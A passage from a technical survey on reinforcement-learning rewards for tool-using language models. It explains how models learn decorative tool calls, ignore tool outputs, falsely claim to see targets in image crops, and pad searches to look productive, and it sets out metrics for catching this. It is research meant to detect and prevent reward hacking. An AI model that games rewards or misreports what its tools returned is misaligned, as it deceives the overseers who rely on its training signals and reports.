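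Another version of the reward gave half of the total for repeating the reference outputs in the answer. This comes closer to rewarding the link between tool outputs and the answer, but it required the exact digits. Only 57% of numerical outputs appeared exactly in the answers, while 92% appeared to within 1%, so sensible rounding often lost reward. This version was also the least stable in training.

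### A reward for not calling too often

*S1-VL* (2026), from the developer ScienceOne AI, describes the opposite failure. The model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. The original reward was

R = 0.5 r_acc + 0.3 r_con + 0.2 r_tool.

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer. The consistency score r_con averages two verdicts: whether the reasoning supports the answer, and whether the last crop shows enough to answer the question. The tool score r_tool was meant to discourage needless calls, so it was highest for zero or one call and lower for two or more. During training, the model stopped calling the tool altogether.

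The developers blame the full marks given for making zero calls. They add that early in training, answering without a crop was the safer way to earn r_con, because there was no crop to judge. A model that could not yet use the tool well risked a penalty that it could avoid by answering directly.

Their revision sets r_tool to 0 for no calls and 1 for a single call, and adds a bonus of 1 for making at least one call. r_tool and the bonus each have a weight of 0.1, and the weights of the answer and consistency terms stay the same. The following totals assume that the answer is right, that the reasoning supports it, and that r_con depends only on the reasoning when there is no crop.

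| Behaviour | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, crop judged insufficient | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One call, crop judged sufficient | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the revised reward, a single tool call always raises the total for a right answer, which no call could do under the original. This holds even if the crop is useless, because the two tool terms add 0.20 and a bad crop subtracts only 0.15. A model that can already answer correctly can therefore raise its reward by cropping any part of the picture and ignoring the result. A crop that keeps nearly the whole picture might even earn the full 1.00, since the judge checks only whether the crop contains enough information. *CodeV* (2025), which trains a similar model, guards against this by instructing its judge to focus on the main content of the crop, so that very large or cluttered crops usually fail.

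The revision stopped the model from abandoning the tool, and the finished model did very well on tests with high-resolution images. Neither result shows how many calls the model made without using what they returned. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined a similar bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that involved a call. In a model with little earlier experience of cropping, the bonus increased the number of errors that calls corrected, but it also increased the harm that calls did on questions the model could already solve. The bonus mostly made the model call the tool more, not more selectively. *CodeV* is more cautious on tasks that need no close inspection. It keeps the tool reward near zero and subtracts points only for clear misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing.

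The description of the revised reward in *S1-VL* also shows why the first step of the procedure should start from the code. According to the text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but the printed formula has no such rule. Under the formula, a wrong answer after one call could earn as much as 0.5.

### An exercise: classifying a five-part reward

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop. Their reward has no term for the final answer. It is a good one to practice checking because its terms look thorough and one of them depends on running the tools.

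| Term | Weight | How it works | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | One third each for an existing tool name, the required parameters and a call that runs without error | The call, and whether the output is an error |
| Coverage | 0.5 | Share of reference steps matched in the right order, comparing tool names and parameter names but not values | The call |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | A penalty for calls beyond a budget of about one and a half times the reference number | The number of calls |
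| Tool name | 0.2 | Share of calls that name a tool from the reference solution | The call |
| Argument values | 0.1 | Share of values that agree with the reference in the matched calls | The call, and indirectly earlier outputs |

The efficiency term is never positive, so a model can earn at most 1.3. Suppose a task needs four calls, and each call after the first takes all its values from an earlier output. A model that makes the first call correctly and then stops earns 0.5 for validity, 0.125 for coverage, 0.2 for tool names and 0.1 for argument values. The total is 0.925, or 71% of the maximum, for making one of the four calls.

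Suppose the model writes all four calls in the right order but invents the values in the last three, so those calls return errors. Validity falls to 0.75, which adds 0.375 to the reward. Coverage and tool names still earn full marks, and argument values earn 0.025, for a total of 1.10. In this example, reading the outputs would add only the remaining 0.20, and the model's final answer to the user doesn't affect the reward.

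All four models that Abdelaziz and colleagues trained with such a reward improved, though an auditor might expect poor results from it. On τ²-bench, where a model has to resolve requests from a simulated customer, the gains ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 points. One likely reason is that memory doesn't help in these tasks. A model that can recall where Hemingway was born still has to look up the balance of an invented bank account. The full chain also earns the most reward, and a model that already handles tools fairly well may complete it easily.

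They also retrained one of the models with each term removed in turn. Removing argument values, the term with the smallest weight, reduced the τ²-bench score by 4.2 points, more than removing any other single term. That term is also the only one that can compare a later call with what an earlier tool returned. But removing it raised the score on a second benchmark by 1.6 points, and the comparison covers only one model.

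### Scoring the untrained model's attempts

The payoffs in an audit done on paper are guesses, but a developer can measure them by running the untrained model and scoring its attempts with the proposed reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on robot arms in *CriticHack*. They labelled each attempt as a success, a failure on the wrong object or another failure, and compared the three groups' average scores.

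In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. A learned reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. Both were well above the average of 0.32 for all attempts, which was low because most attempts accomplished little. Although the model scored successes higher, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9.

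The mathematics behind this applies to training that penalises drift from the starting model. When the optimisation is gentle, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average for the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, it competed with all attempts. In a second, cube-stacking task, the robot chose between two cubes, so the comparison was between stacking the wrong cube and stacking the right one. The rule correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Applying the rule took between 120 and 512 attempts per study, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

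In the worked example above, the shortcut could therefore spread even if unskilled attempts to use the tool's results scored higher than 0.59. If most early attempts contained no valid call and the overall average score was 0.3, both behaviours would become more common and attempts without a valid call would become rarer.

The check is harder to apply to tool use than to drawers. A camera shows which drawer opened, but a transcript does not show whether a model used a tool's output, so the labels would have to come from a rough rule or from tests that alter the output. The check also depends on behaviours the untrained model already produces, and Luo and colleagues note that training can create new ones.

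### Which behaviour training will find

Both kinds of audit identify the behaviour a reward would reinforce. Whether a model learns that behaviour depends on how often it occurs during training. When Liu and colleagues trained a search model with their stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages, the violation occurred in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts. The loophole was real, but the penalty did not measurably reduce how often the model used it.

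Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a similar gap between opportunity and harm in small programming models. Zhang's audit sampled 16 solutions per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the official tests but failed a much larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But such programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, and models trained on the weak tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind models trained on the stronger ones. Zhang writes that the audit measures "exposure, not final damage". The experiments covered only short training runs and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might exploit the same tests more.

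An audit can also miss a behaviour that nobody thought to write down. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists faults in a model's training environments, including a reward that grew with the number of tool calls. That fault is easy to spot in a formula, but many of the kinds of fault on the list were first found in the model's own attempts, not in code reviews.

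## Why training settles on the shortcut

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on how the training algorithm uses scores to change the model's weights. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why training produces decorative calls, where the model doesn't use what the tool returns. The model may learn the easiest reward terms first. It may get the same credit for a right answer however it reached it. The training questions may not require the tool. The tool may fail without indicating what went wrong. Each explanation has some evidence, but none fits every case.

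### How the algorithm assigns credit

Most of the models discussed here learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps for each question.

1. The model makes a group of G attempts. Sun and Kazakov used groups of eight.
2. A program scores every attempt, which gives the rewards R₁ to R_G.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: A_i = (R_i − mean) / std.
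4. The training step makes the tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote in attempt i more probable if A_i is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

Suppose that a group of eight attempts at a knowledge-graph question earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Attempts | What the model did | Reward | Advantage of each |
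|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Used the graph's output, right answer | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | Made a decorative call, right answer | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 | Used the graph's output but got lost, wrong answer | 0 | −1.29 |
| 1 | Made a decorative call, wrong answer | 0 | −1.29 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484, or about 0.77, whether or not the model used the tool's output. Adding structural checks would not separate the two behaviours either. If all eight attempts pass the checks, every reward and the mean rise by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

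Equal credit alone does not favour the shortcut, but in this group the attempts with decorative calls were right three times in four, and the attempts that used the graph only two times in four. The average advantage is therefore +0.26 for attempts that ignored the graph and −0.26 for those that used it. Training moves the model towards whichever behaviour scores better at the time, and a model that is still learning to use the graph may well score better by answering from memory.

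*TACO* (2026) identifies the uniform advantage within each attempt as the reason that outcome rewards cannot tell useful calls from useless ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give small reward terms more influence than their weights suggest. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right, but one scores 0.9 instead of 1 because it fails a minor format check. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. On a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, the answer term cancels out and only the structural terms rank the attempts.

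This probably mattered in the knowledge-graph study, where about 0.1% of the model's answers were right when reinforcement learning began. At that rate, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain an exact match, so nearly all of the early learning must have come from the structural reward terms and partial credit for shared words.

Leaving out the division is not an easy fix. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) left it out when training a small model on a tool-calling task, and the model never learned the required output format.

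### Easy reward terms first

Sun and Kazakov suggest that their four-part reward encouraged the model to make calls that pass a structural check rather than do the harder task of using what the calls returned.

The clearest evidence that models learn easy reward terms first is from mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition problems with one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a full length score within about the first 100 of its 500 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained under GRPO, reducing the weight of the length term to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on one hard test by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Developers who try to fix a step reward by halving its weight may therefore see no change.

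Giving the length point only to right answers worked better. Accuracy on the same test rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, although far more answers ran over the limit. This stops a model from collecting the easy reward on questions it gets wrong. It would not make a model read its tool outputs, because a right answer from memory still earns both points.

The comparison with tool use is imperfect because the mathematics task had a separate reward term for the harder goal, whereas the knowledge-graph reward has no term for using a tool's output. Using the output could therefore increase the reward only through the other terms.

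The knowledge-graph model also seems to have given up the path reward, which was easy to earn. It had learned to follow the reference chain by imitation, but after reinforcement learning it probably earned nothing for that term. Stopping after one call and answering from memory may have been the quickest way to raise the answer score.

A Llama model in the same study is even harder to explain this way. Sun and Kazakov trained it with a reward weighted three quarters toward using a variety of commands and getting non-empty responses. Within 50 steps it had stopped calling the graph, and presumably lost that part of the reward, while its accuracy rose. Writing a working call may have been difficult for this model, which had made calls in only 44.4% of its attempts before training.

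### Equal credit for equal answers

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. They looked for attempts in which the model called the tool without using the picture it returned. They counted an attempt if the model was already nearly certain of the right answer before its first crop, or if none of its crops helped appreciably more than a random one would have. On V*, a test with questions about small details in large images, 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts and 34.6% of Mini-o3's met at least one of these criteria.

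They hypothesise that training on outcomes alone is the common cause. If both answers are right, an attempt that used the crop earns the same reward as one that ignored it, and nothing penalises needless tool calls. They write that testing this would take matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

DeepEyes did not in fact train on outcomes alone. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, call their rewards outcome-driven, but the formula is

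R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool.

R_acc scores the answer and R_format penalises badly structured output. The last term is a bonus that the model receives only if its answer is correct and it made at least one crop. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the bonus as the product of two yes-or-no tests, one for each condition, and neither test depends on what the crop shows.

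With a bonus of 1, and leaving out the format term, the totals are as follows.

| Attempt | Total |
|---|---|
| Right answer, crop used | 2 |
| Right answer, crop ignored | 2 |
| Right answer, no crop | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 |

The two kinds of right answer with a crop still get equal credit, but the reward now also favours a pointless crop over none.

Zheng and colleagues trained another version without the bonus, leaving only the rewards for answers and format, and it soon stopped cropping. The bonus had kept the model calling the tool. Equal credit can explain why the model didn't need to use the crops, but not why it kept making them.

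Shared credit can also directly discourage tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds up the advantages of all tool-call tokens. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the sum is negative exactly when the wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the right ones. Suppose each right attempt in the group of eight above uses 20 tokens for tool calls and each wrong one uses 40, over the same number of turns. The sum is then 5 × 0.77 × 20 − 3 × 1.29 × 40, or about −77, even though most of the answers are right. In the training runs that the paper examines, the sum was negative in most batches, and a declining share of tool calls ran successfully.

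Hard questions need more lookups and fail more often, so the penalty could discourage thorough searching in particular. A model that makes one short call, or none, would be less exposed to the penalty.

### Questions that do not need the tool

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, repeated the training of DeepEyes to see when it stopped relying on its crops. They used the released code and the same 47,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each of 256 questions per step, and tested the model every ten steps until training ended at step 80. The model has the whole image in its context from the start, so without the tool it can still draw on the image as well as on memory.

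| Measure on V* | Early in training | After 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Claims to see the target in a crop that lacks it | 51.7% | 100% |
| Fails to see the target in a crop that shows it | 24.6% | 0% |

For the last two measures, the researchers replaced the model's first crop with one they had chosen and read what the model wrote next. By the end of training, the model described the target as visible in every crop. Its accuracy with the tool was 85.5%, only 2.2 percentage points higher than without it. On a second test, HR-Bench 4K, the finished model scored 2 points lower with the tool than without it.

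Zhao and colleagues think that many of the training questions did not require a crop, and that fewer required one as the model improved. When the model can answer a question from the whole image, it gets the full reward whether or not it uses the crop. As such questions become more common, fewer groups contain an attempt that did better because the model looked at the crop.

The released version of DeepEyes often gives or implies an answer before it uses its zoom tool. Asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose that option, and only then zoomed in. It had stated or implied an answer before first zooming in on 88.0% of the V* questions, and its final answer was the same on 95.2% of those.

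The original study supports part of this account. Zheng and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same questions but let it reason only in text. It scored 88.5% on V*, compared with 71.2% before training and 90.1% for DeepEyes, so nearly all of the gain on this test was possible without cropping. On larger images the gap was much wider, with the text-only model at 60.8% and DeepEyes at 72.6%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* also attributes most of the improvement from this kind of training to better performance without the tool, and finds that the training affected tool use mainly by making it less harmful to have a tool.

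To choose suitable questions, Zheng and colleagues removed those that the untrained model always or never got right. They kept questions about fine visual detail only if the correct crop made them solvable, but these questions may also be solvable without a crop. They applied the crop filter only once, before training, and to only one of their three sources of questions.

They also interpreted the training very differently, as growing skill in using visual evidence. They saw the model explore at random for 20 steps, crop heavily until about step 45, and then crop less often and more accurately. Both descriptions could be true, because a model can learn to aim a crop at the right object without learning to check what comes back. The measure of aim compares the requested region with the object's position, so it does not depend on what the model writes afterwards.

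In the replication, accuracy without the tool and false claims about crops rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other. Later experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions is not the whole cause. They trained a new model on questions about very small objects, and for most of these they required that a correct crop would help the current model. Without this selection, and without a reward for answering directly when possible, the rate of false claims on random crops was 7.4%, compared with 2.2% for the full method. When they kept both but skipped a short stage of imitating worked examples, the rate was 96.3%. The starting model therefore made far more difference than the selection. However, the comparison may understate how much the questions matter, because even the unselected ones were designed to need a close look.

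The explanation also fits the knowledge graph less well, because the original Qwen model could answer only 28% of those test questions from memory in ten attempts. But GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, so questions the model could sometimes answer from memory may still have supplied most of the early signal for right answers.

### Failures that explain nothing

Sun and Kazakov link the difficulty of learning to use their graph to its bare interface. They describe four channels through which an interface can provide a learning signal or fail to:

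- Silent failure: a failed lookup returns an empty list. At least 99% of the erroneous calls in their runs got this same response, whereas a Python error names the faulty line.
- Symbolic schema: the graph identifies entities by codes such as m.0d3k14 and relations by dotted names, which are rare in the text that models learn from before this training.
- Opaque intermediate state: the model must copy these codes exactly from one call to the next, and any rewording breaks the chain.
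- Weak prior: the model has shown no earlier skill at navigating Freebase, unlike Python or web search.

A model learns to use a tool more slowly when failures give no clue about their cause. In the payoff calculation for the shortcut, this slower learning means that answering from memory keeps its advantage for longer. The one-call model also settled on the only command that never returns an empty list, which is consistent with this explanation.

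Sun and Kazakov also sorted the 2,119 errors of their most accurate 7-billion-parameter model by channel and assigned 55.2% of them to silent failure. Because that model did use the graph, this figure describes how real use goes wrong and doesn't explain why another model avoided the graph. When they replaced the relation in each of this model's calls with the right one, accuracy rose by only 0.20 percentage points, and replacing the entity instead raised it by only 0.42 points. An error message that named one wrong argument might therefore have done little for this model's accuracy.

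One experiment tested better error messages directly. Instead of an empty list, the model received a message that the entity was missing from the graph or that the relation did not apply to it. With the reward for varied commands and non-empty responses, the best accuracy in two runs was 37.0% and 36.5%, compared with 34.0% without the messages, a difference of five or six answers on 200 questions.

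A later reward gave credit when a returned entity appeared in the answer. With this reward, better messages did not prevent a collapse, and both runs fell to 0% exact match and about one call per question. The messages also added text that the model could copy to earn the reward, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of better messages. Requiring two different successful calls before the model could earn the credit prevented the collapse in all three runs for as long as they lasted. None of these runs used the four-part reward that produced the one-call model, so the effect of better messages on that shortcut is still unknown.

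Decorative calls can occur without uninformative failures. An image crop is easy to interpret, yet DeepEyes still didn't use its crops. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in research agents whose tools return readable text. They blame a different feature of the interface, which is that an observer can't easily see whether a retrieved passage influenced the answer.

### Why the training curves look healthy

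Developers often look for reward hacking by comparing reward with accuracy. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model has probably found a way to exploit the reward. Developers using this comparison would have missed the shortcut in the knowledge-graph study, because reward and accuracy stayed closely correlated throughout.

The formula makes this unsurprising. Once the model has learned to satisfy the structural checks, their scores hardly change. If c is their constant contribution to the average of the four terms, the reward is

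R = ¼ r_out + c.

Any further change in the reward then comes from the answer score, so the reward and the answer score are almost perfectly correlated regardless of where the answers come from. Accuracy was improving even though the model was not using the graph.

If reward rises while accuracy falls, developers can see that the model is giving up correct answers to earn reward. This happened with the reward for returned entities, where the total reward peaked just as accuracy had fallen to zero. But developers can't use this comparison to detect a model that gets more answers right while ignoring its tool. In the DeepEyes replication, accuracy rose both with and without the tool while the model's claims about its crops became worthless. To notice the problem during training, a developer would have had to track accuracy without the tool or how the model responded to altered tool outputs.

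### Which explanations fit together

The four explanations are compatible. Under equal credit, a model that answers correctly gets the same reward whether or not it uses the tool's output, and some questions can be answered correctly without the tool. Reward terms for structure can keep a model making calls that it would otherwise drop, as the bonus did for DeepEyes. An uninformative interface delays the point at which using the output earns more reward than the shortcut.

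Models can also learn the shortcut without structural step rewards. The research agents that Ma and colleagues studied made decorative calls when the only structural check was a format score. Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a model trained without worked examples. Its reward had no bonus for calling the tool and sometimes gave extra credit for a right answer without a call, yet the model still claimed to see the target in nearly every random crop. This result covers only what the model wrote straight after a crop, not whether the crop affected its final answer, but it shows that removing a call bonus does not guarantee that a model will read what its tool returns.

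Wang and colleagues propose matched runs that would vary only the reward. Separating all four explanations would take a larger experiment, with changes made one at a time and then in combination.

| Explanation | What to change |
|---|---|
| Easy terms first | Introduce the structural terms only after the answer score has improved |
| Equal credit | Give more reward to right answers that depended on the output |
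| Questions that do not need the tool | Ask about invented facts that exist only in the tool |
| Uninformative failures | Replace empty lists with messages that name the error |

Every run would need to start from the same model, given how much the starting model mattered for Zhao and colleagues, and each condition would need several runs. The researchers would also have to measure both how often the model calls the tool and how often it uses the result, because a model that stops calling the tool also stops making calls whose results it ignores.

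Training on invented facts with the original four-part reward would be especially useful. If the model learned to read the graph, that would mean the structural terms are harmful mainly where the model can answer from memory. If it still made one perfunctory call and guessed, that would mean the reward or the interface is enough to produce the shortcut, even when the shortcut rarely gives the right answer.

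## Counting tool calls and measuring their diversity

The easiest way to look for tool calls whose results the model ignores is to count the calls in the training logs. This requires no extra model runs or reference answers, only a record of which tool the model called in each attempt and with what arguments. The counts don't show what the model did with the results, so they can help an auditor choose which runs to inspect, but they can't prove whether the model used those results.

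### What to record

| Measure | How to compute it | What to look out for |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | All calls divided by all attempts | A fall towards one or zero, or a climb to the limit |
| Share of the most used tool | Calls to that tool divided by all calls | A steady rise towards 100% |
| Repeated calls | Share of calls that match an earlier call in the same attempt | A rise |
| Distinct arguments | Number of different arguments divided by number of calls | A fall |
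| Normalised entropy | The formula below | A steady fall |

The first two measures would have flagged the one-call model on the knowledge graph as its calls fell to one per question, always to the same command.

A rising number of tool calls can also be a bad sign. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent rewarded only for the overlap between its answer and the reference. The agent issued far more queries than it needed, many of them nearly identical, and its accuracy did not improve. Verma warns that such an agent can look productive on a dashboard that shows only the number of searches.

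Counting repeated calls catches the crudest form of this reward hacking. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) includes automatic checks for consecutive repeats and for commands that do nothing. Its developers added them because an agent that reran the same test command several times could appear, to a judging model, to have kept trying to fix a problem. A check for exact repeats misses calls that are slightly reworded, so Verma's later reward also measures how similar the queries are.

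Tool-call arguments matter most when the model has only one tool. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a model with a zoom tool to answer questions about the three-dimensional layout of photographed scenes. One run added the bonus from DeepEyes, which rewards correct answers that involve a crop. The share of attempts with a crop rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy was only 59.9%. In a run without the bonus, the model almost stopped cropping and accuracy was 59.2%.

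To find out whether the extra crops covered more of the picture, they sampled 50 attempts per question from each model at step 40. They measured the overlap between pairs of crops, which is the area two crops share divided by the area they cover together. The model with the bonus made about three times as many crops, but the extra crops mostly covered the same places, with an average overlap of 0.557 compared with 0.554 for the other model.

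### Normalised entropy

Entropy summarises how widely the calls are spread over the tools. The normalised version, which Ma and colleagues use, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools available. A tool with no calls adds nothing to the sum. Dividing by log K keeps the result between 0 and 1.

If every call goes to one command, as in the one-call model, that command's share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so H = 0.

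If a model spreads its calls evenly over four commands, each share is ¼. The sum is then log 4, and dividing by log 4 gives H = 1.

The third example comes from Ma and colleagues, who retrained the research agent DeepResearcher with a wider set of tools. Web searches made up 94.6% of its calls, and 3.2% used a browser to read a page. They built four kinds of tool but switched off the local document search for non-medical questions, so K is probably 3. If the remaining 2.2% of calls went to the knowledge graph, then with natural logarithms the three terms are 0.053, 0.110 and 0.084. Dividing their sum, 0.247, by log 3 (1.099) gives H ≈ 0.22. With K = 4 the same calls would give 0.18, so two entropy values are comparable only if they use the same K.

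The formula doesn't work when there is only one tool, because log 1 is 0. It also has no natural value when the model makes no calls. Some software reports 0 in that case, which makes a model that never uses a tool look the same as one that always uses the same tool. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026), an agent that answers directly and an agent that only searches both have a tool entropy of 0. The number of calls per question would distinguish them.

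### How often to record

A developer can compute all these measures at every training step, because training produces new attempts anyway. Results on a fixed set of test questions are easier to compare over time, but they take extra computation. Sun and Kazakov tested their models every 50 steps. With one of their later rewards, the model made 3.00 calls per question at step 250 and 1.00 at step 300, so even tests this frequent showed only the values before and after the drop.

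Records of tool calls from training and testing need separate charts. Models usually sample their text at random during training, but Sun and Kazakov's models always chose the most probable next token in tests. Random sampling makes calls more varied, so a drop in diversity from training to testing may reflect only the change in sampling.

Logged call counts can also correct an impression of how much an agent searches. Another of Verma's agents earned points for answers that shared words with the retrieved passages and lost points for extra, repeated or malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its training score rose to about 0.50 while its exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The log for step 1,000 records only about one query per question, although Verma writes that this agent learned to search a lot.

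### Entropy in two research agents

Ma and colleagues published entropy curves for two agents. DeepResearcher, which learned from format and answer scores, spread its calls over fewer and fewer tools as training went on. The entropy of their own agent, whose rewards also depended on the evidence it cited, fluctuated more at first and then settled at an intermediate level. They interpret the decline as tool-call hacking and the early fluctuation as exploration. They labeled the falling curve with the original DeepResearcher's name, not the name they gave the retrained version, so it may not end at 0.22.

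The shares are more informative than the entropy here, because an agent with the search and browser shares reversed would have the same entropy of 0.22 but a very different problem. The search tool returns titles, addresses and short snippets, while the browser extracts relevant content from a page. The retrained agent made about 30 searches for every page it opened, so it must have worked mostly from snippets.

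The retrained agent was nearly as accurate as the original DeepResearcher despite its narrow pattern of tool calls. A judging model scored it 2.4 to 3.2 points lower on five of seven question sets and slightly higher on the other two. The agent with evidence-based rewards beat both on all seven, but it also learned from worked examples written by a stronger model, so its lead does not show that varied tool use improves answers.

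### What low and high diversity can mean

A task may need only one tool. The *Search-R1* model had only a search engine and often used it well. Arigbabu likewise notes that low tool entropy may reflect appropriate specialisation, and recommends treating entropy as a reason to inspect the logs, not as a quality score. In synthetic logs that Arigbabu created to test the measures, an agent that only searches has an entropy of 0 and succeeds in 72% of runs, while an agent that searches and writes code has an entropy of 0.72 bits and succeeds in 61%. These logs illustrate the point but are not evidence about real agents.

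Low diversity is stronger evidence of reward hacking when the task can't be done with so few tools. The one-call model on the knowledge graph is an example, because a real lookup there takes at least two commands. It therefore helps to work out, before training, the smallest set of tools that a typical question requires.

High diversity is even weaker evidence. A model could call all four graph commands on every question, ignore everything they return and score a perfect 1. Arigbabu's study also includes a harmless case in which an agent that writes study plans called the same four planning tools in the same order every time because the developer had fixed the sequence. Its tool entropy was 2 bits, the maximum for four tools, even though the agent didn't choose which tools to call.

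### Within a question, across questions and across tasks

A single entropy figure for a whole run mixes two kinds of variety. A model may try several tools on one question, or it may use different tools for different questions. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two for the reasoning that a model writes, and the same identity holds for its choice of tools:

H(C) = I(X; C) + H(C | X).

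Here X is the question and C is the tool called. H(C) is the entropy of all calls together, this time not divided by log K. H(C | X) is the entropy of the calls for a single question, averaged over questions. The mutual information I(X; C) measures how much the choice of tool depends on the question.

Suppose that half the questions need a search engine and half need a calculator. The values below are in bits.

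| Behaviour | All calls together | Within a question | Dependence on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls both tools once on every question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calls only the tool that fits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always calls the search engine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that calls everything indiscriminately gets the same overall figure as one that chooses correctly every time, and only the other two columns show the difference.

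Wang and colleagues found that reasoning can look varied on each question and still follow a template unrelated to the question's content. Across their experiments, an estimate of the mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. They did not test this on tool choices.

Measuring variety within a question requires several attempts at it, which group relative policy optimization already supplies. But with few calls per question, the estimate of H(C | X) tends to be too low, which makes the model look more responsive to the question than it is. A simple check is to assign the attempts to questions at random and repeat the calculation. Any dependence that remains between calls and questions comes from the small sample.

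Even a high value does not show that the model uses the results. A model can learn which tool suits a question, call it and then answer from memory. The measure is even less useful when applied to tool arguments, because a search query usually copies names from the question and so automatically depends on the question.

Comparing an agent's calls across tasks is a better test of whether a habit is rigid. Ma and colleagues gave their agents biomedical questions and a biomedical database that had not been available in training. In some tests they also added a deliberately irrelevant tool. DeepResearcher kept almost the same lopsided distribution of calls throughout, while the agent with evidence-based rewards changed its distribution with the task and the tools. Yet adding the irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score on one biomedical set from 38.9 to 31.8. If its distribution was stable,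 something else about its behaviour must have changed, such as what it searched for or how it used the results.

### Paying for diversity

After their four-part reward had produced a model that used only one command, Sun and Kazakov tried paying for variety directly. The new reward was

R = ¼ r_out + ½ r_type + ¼ r_usage.

r_out is the same answer score as before. r_type is the number of different commands the model used, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r_usage is the share of calls that returned something.

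If the scaling divides by four, a model that tries all four commands, gets a non-empty result each time and answers wrongly earns 0.75. The full lookup in the invented Hemingway example, which needs only two of the commands, also earns 0.75 with a right answer.

At first the reward seemed to work. At step 100 the model made 2.30 calls per question, and its correct-via-tool rate was 3.03%, or 107 questions, up from one question under the four-part reward. A comparison with and without tools also showed that the tools now helped. But accuracy had hardly changed, at 32.2% compared with 32.5%. Another 1,027 right answers contained nothing the graph had returned, and in 41% of all attempts every response was empty or unrelated to the reference facts.

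Then the output format broke down. By step 150 the model was writing its calls inside the text reserved for reasoning. By step 200 the software could no longer parse them, and by step 250 the model was repeating itself and exact match was close to zero. Sun and Kazakov explain that the reward encouraged varied commands but did nothing to preserve the format. When the model was held closer to its starting version, training with the same reward remained stable to at least step 400.

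The model did not earn the diversity reward by cheating here, because calls that the software can't parse presumably earn nothing. The high diversity at step 100 did not predict what came next. A log that counted both the calls the model wrote and the calls that ran would have shown the two counts diverging.

Other designs have avoided this outcome. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a small model delegates parts of a problem to tools and other models. Its reward has four equally weighted terms, for a right answer, valid format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity term depends on reaching a set number of different tools, and using more earns nothing extra. Using different tools therefore earns at most one eighth of the total reward, compared with one half on the knowledge graph, and a quarter of the total depends on valid format. The finished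 system did well on several benchmarks. However, its reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, and the knowledge-graph model was still working at step 100.

Kim and colleagues encouraged variety in everything the model wrote instead of rewarding tool calls. Whenever the randomness of its text fell below a target, the training objective pushed it back up. Average crop overlap fell to 0.494, and accuracy peaked at 62.9%, the best of their runs. By the end, only about 3% of attempts used the tool, so a ranking based only on calls per question would have placed this model near the bottom. The same method with the tool banned throughout reached 57.8%, so varied crops early in training seem to have helped the model learn to answer without them.

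### Why a rewarded measure stops being a warning sign

A measure is useful as a warning sign only if models that read their tool results tend to score differently on it from models that ignore them. Suppose 80% of models that read their results use a wide range of tools, compared with 20% of models that ignore them. Seeing a model use a wide range then raises the odds that it reads its results fourfold, for example from even odds to four to one. If training rewards a wide range, both kinds of model will learn to use one. Once 95% of each kind do, seeing a wide range no longer changes the odds.

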